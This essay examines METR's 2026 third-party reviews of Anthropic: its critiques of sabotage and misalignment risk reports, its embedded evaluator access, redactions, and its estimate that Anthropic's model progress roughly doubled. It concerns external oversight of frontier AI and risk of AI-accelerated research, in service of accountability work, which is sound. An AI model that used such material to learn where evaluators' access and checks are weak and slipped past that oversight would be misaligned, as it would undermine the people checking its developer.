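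In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR (2026) also used its own evidence, such as its estimate of the length of software tasks the model could complete, so it could compare parts of Anthropic's argument with results that Anthropic had not produced.

METR's May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was its harshest. METR caught the miscounted survey answer and judged the report's evidence inadequate. Because Anthropic planned to revise the report, METR published two reviews, one of the version it had received and one that anticipated the changes. It recommended the original review. If METR had published only the updated one, readers might never have learned how weak the report's first argument was.

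The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A developer can therefore avoid a dispute over redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of its report from the start.

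### From tests to company records

METR also tests Anthropic's models before release, and in 2026 those tests began to be too easy to measure the models' limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR concluded that the model was roughly on trend, partly because Anthropic had shared a little more evidence supporting this.

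By September, most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by the company. It supplemented these with its own tests, which it ran over ten business days. If a model can do nearly everything in an auditor's test set, the auditor learns more from the developer's records than from its own tests, but it also has to trust the developer.

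METR took no payment for that evaluation. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit that draft, and METR approved the final text in the system card.

### The terms announced in October

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the processes that train them. Amodei said Anthropic would give evaluators this access without waiting for other developers.

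Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It was already using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information. Anthropic alone decides what falls into those categories,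 but METR can publicly criticise a redaction.

METR's older agreements did not disappear at once. Three sets of terms produced reports within three weeks:

| Published in 2026 | What METR published | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report | Veto, and redaction of any part |
| 5 November | Assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Redaction of any non-public information |
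| 9 November | Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Review and editing |

The 20 October review was also much lighter than the embedded work. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, because they had started before the new arrangement. After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes but did not change their conclusions. Someone who read about the new terms on 15 October could easily have assumed they covered the review published five days later.

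### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest project at Anthropic, METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may progress faster than anyone can check the results. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in.

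METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It was not paid but received free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

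Anthropic also showed METR measurements from different stages of training, its own estimates of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access went beyond what METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

Press accounts differ on whether METR could use unreleased models, but METR's own text resolves most of the disagreement. METR used at least one unreleased model while the November assessment was under way, but under a different agreement. For the assessment itself, it worked from records and interviews. The model was an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) tested through an interface in a separate evaluation. METR wrote down its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them, and identifies the version as the one the assessment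 calls "Model 3 Early". Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models, while Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says only that it lacked unrestricted access.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

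Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
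|---|---|
| Index scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same comparison with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, with evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Much of the wider range came from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR said the 1.4 figure might be lower because the analysis of Anthropic's models alone understated their earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Progress at Anthropic was also fairly slow just before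 late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

The dates when Anthropic's staff got access to new models were among the most useful things METR saw. Suppose a model scores 19 points above its predecessor, and staff get it 12 months after the predecessor but the public gets it after 15. An outsider who uses the release date calculates a pace of about 15 points a year, or 1.5 times the old rate of 10. The true pace is 19 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate. If the company never releases the model, the outsider has no date to use.

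METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish, and most of the ideas may fail.

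### What Anthropic removed

The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact anything non-public, a broader right than the October announcement suggests for future work. Anthropic did not remove METR's main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening lines that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

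METR could at least show readers where information was missing, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and other notes in the text. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The harm from the redactions is clearest in METR's forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which is perhaps the report's most alarming finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so a scientist who suspects that METR overlooked one cannot check. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reader might have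 reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it.

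The reason is better than most that companies give for secrecy. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it is dangerous too. But Anthropic would want to keep the same details from its competitors even if it had no interest in safety, so outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. The danger of publication is also no reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator or a second evaluator who would keep it confidential. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

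### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Alongside the assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim on 14 August.

METR had also read the private version of the report, which expressed less certainty. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

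METR showed that the public sentence expressed more confidence than Anthropic had. It did not show that the sentence was false, because 1.97 and Anthropic's central estimate are both below two. No measurement of research speed can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, yet anyone who read only the public report would have thought that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling. An auditor without the private version could have suspected the overstatement but not established it.

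The November estimate of "about twice" measures something different from the August claim, so it does not refute that claim either. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI. In November, METR compared how fast models improved in two periods, whatever the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised it from 1 to about 1.8. That is still below two, and the figure is for October, when Anthropic had newer models than in the summer. Headlines that compared the two figures directly made the disagreement look larger than it was.

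The clearer disagreement was over the early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy. METR thought the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it, though it accepted that their catastrophic risk was low. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

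On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had called it plausible that Anthropic met the threshold in July, but Anthropic gave a different reason and conceded nothing about the summer.

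The timing suggests that METR had some influence but does not prove it. Anthropic's private August report shows that the company already had doubts, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose them. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so Anthropic may have been moving towards the announcement anyway.

### Gyges's case against METR

Before either the new terms or the November reports existed, a newsletter writer had already argued that METR could not do the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, was responding to Amodei's essay, which had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The argument has five premises:

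1. METR's staff have close social ties to the people they would be checking.
2. METR is far too small to check a company of Anthropic's size.
3. It accepts free tokens, which are worth money.
4. Some of its funding comes from sources connected with Anthropic.
5. Anthropic can end its access at any time.

Gyges thinks the social ties are the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people under audit, or if their managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. METR's disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but it does not remove the ties.

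The best reply is that METR has criticised Anthropic anyway. In May it wrote that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion, and in November that the company's public claim was less informative than it should have been. Mowshowitz also notes that the METR team had not expected a large speed-up, so its members were not just confirming what they already believed. Still, the finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast might encourage investors, and the company was weeks away from selling shares. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

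Gyges contrasts METR's staff of about 35, few of whom evaluate models, with the thousands who work at Anthropic. METR can afford to grow. Its *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. The November assessment also shows that two and a half people can answer a large question if the company has already collected the data. But Amodei's essay gave embedded evaluators much more to do, including verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and examining training. METR staff have argued that companies' reluctance to share information limits this work more than METR's capacity does. That was convincing when METR had little access, but six people with access like an employee's will probably have more records than they have time to examine.

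METR states that AI companies have provided it with access and tokens, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Gyges does not suspect METR of reselling the tokens, but points out that they are the main product these companies sell. When METR uses tokens for its own research, they work like income, and losing them would hurt METR. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. METR could resolve most of this concern by paying for at least some of the tokens it uses in its other work.

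The funding links involve Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. According to Gyges, its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut its direct tie with Coefficient Giving but recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.

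Anthropic's own documents show another link, as they name Karnofsky as an author of the October 2025 sabotage report, the first that METR reviewed. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money to METR, but admits to having no proof. The links are real, but none of them shows that a donor has tried to influence a finding. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, it makes up about 14% of that total. METR could survive without the $10 million, but might well prefer to keep it.

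Gyges ranks revocable access last. That seems wrong here, because friends can still criticise each other, but an evaluator whom the company has shut out can no longer see its records. Anthropic's announcement does not make METR's access permanent. Expelling METR would be embarrassing after such a public promise, so a more realistic danger is that Anthropic would decline a few more requests each year, as the terms of the November assessment allow. Bank supervisors don't have that problem, because a bank cannot refuse them. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

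METR concedes part of the conclusion. It says its work does not assure anyone that a company or its models are safe, and it has tried before to correct the belief that it officially oversees the laboratories. So METR is not the kind of check Amodei means when he refers to a bank supervisor. But Gyges goes too far in treating a body that cannot stop a company as one that cannot check it at all, because without METR the public would still have only "not yet by a factor of 2".

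### Scored on four steps

METR was most successful at detection. It found a difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it published that no outsider could have seen, and it placed unreleased models on a timeline. Its main limits were that Anthropic could refuse requests and that the staff had time for only a few questions.

METR could be firm about the 1.97 figure because it is arithmetic, but it went no further than "plausible" on the threshold, and its overall estimate ranged from a modest speed-up to a tripling. This uncertainty came mostly from ambiguous evidence and the lack of an agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research, rather than from Anthropic's control over the text.

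METR published its conclusions in its own words, including the unwelcome ones, and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. Independent scientists therefore lacked much of what they would need to test the finding. METR's correction also came late, almost twelve weeks after the press covered the August claim. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for nearly half a year of earlier progress.

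METR's assessments were weakest in their effect on Anthropic. Anthropic had no duty to answer METR, correct the August report or slow anything down, and its filing five days later may have had other causes. The clearest effect of any of these reviews was modest. Anthropic planned a revision after METR criticised its report in the spring.

Some guessed numbers help show where an improvement would matter most. Suppose METR has a 90% chance of detecting a false claim of this kind, a 70% chance of then reaching a firm conclusion, and a 90% chance of stating it, and that there is a 30% chance somebody acts on it in time. The chance that the false claim is exposed and acted on is then 17%. Perfect access would raise that only to 19%, by making detection certain, while a rule that doubled the chance of a response would raise it to 34%. The laws that California and Amodei have proposed would mainly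 affect the chance of a response.
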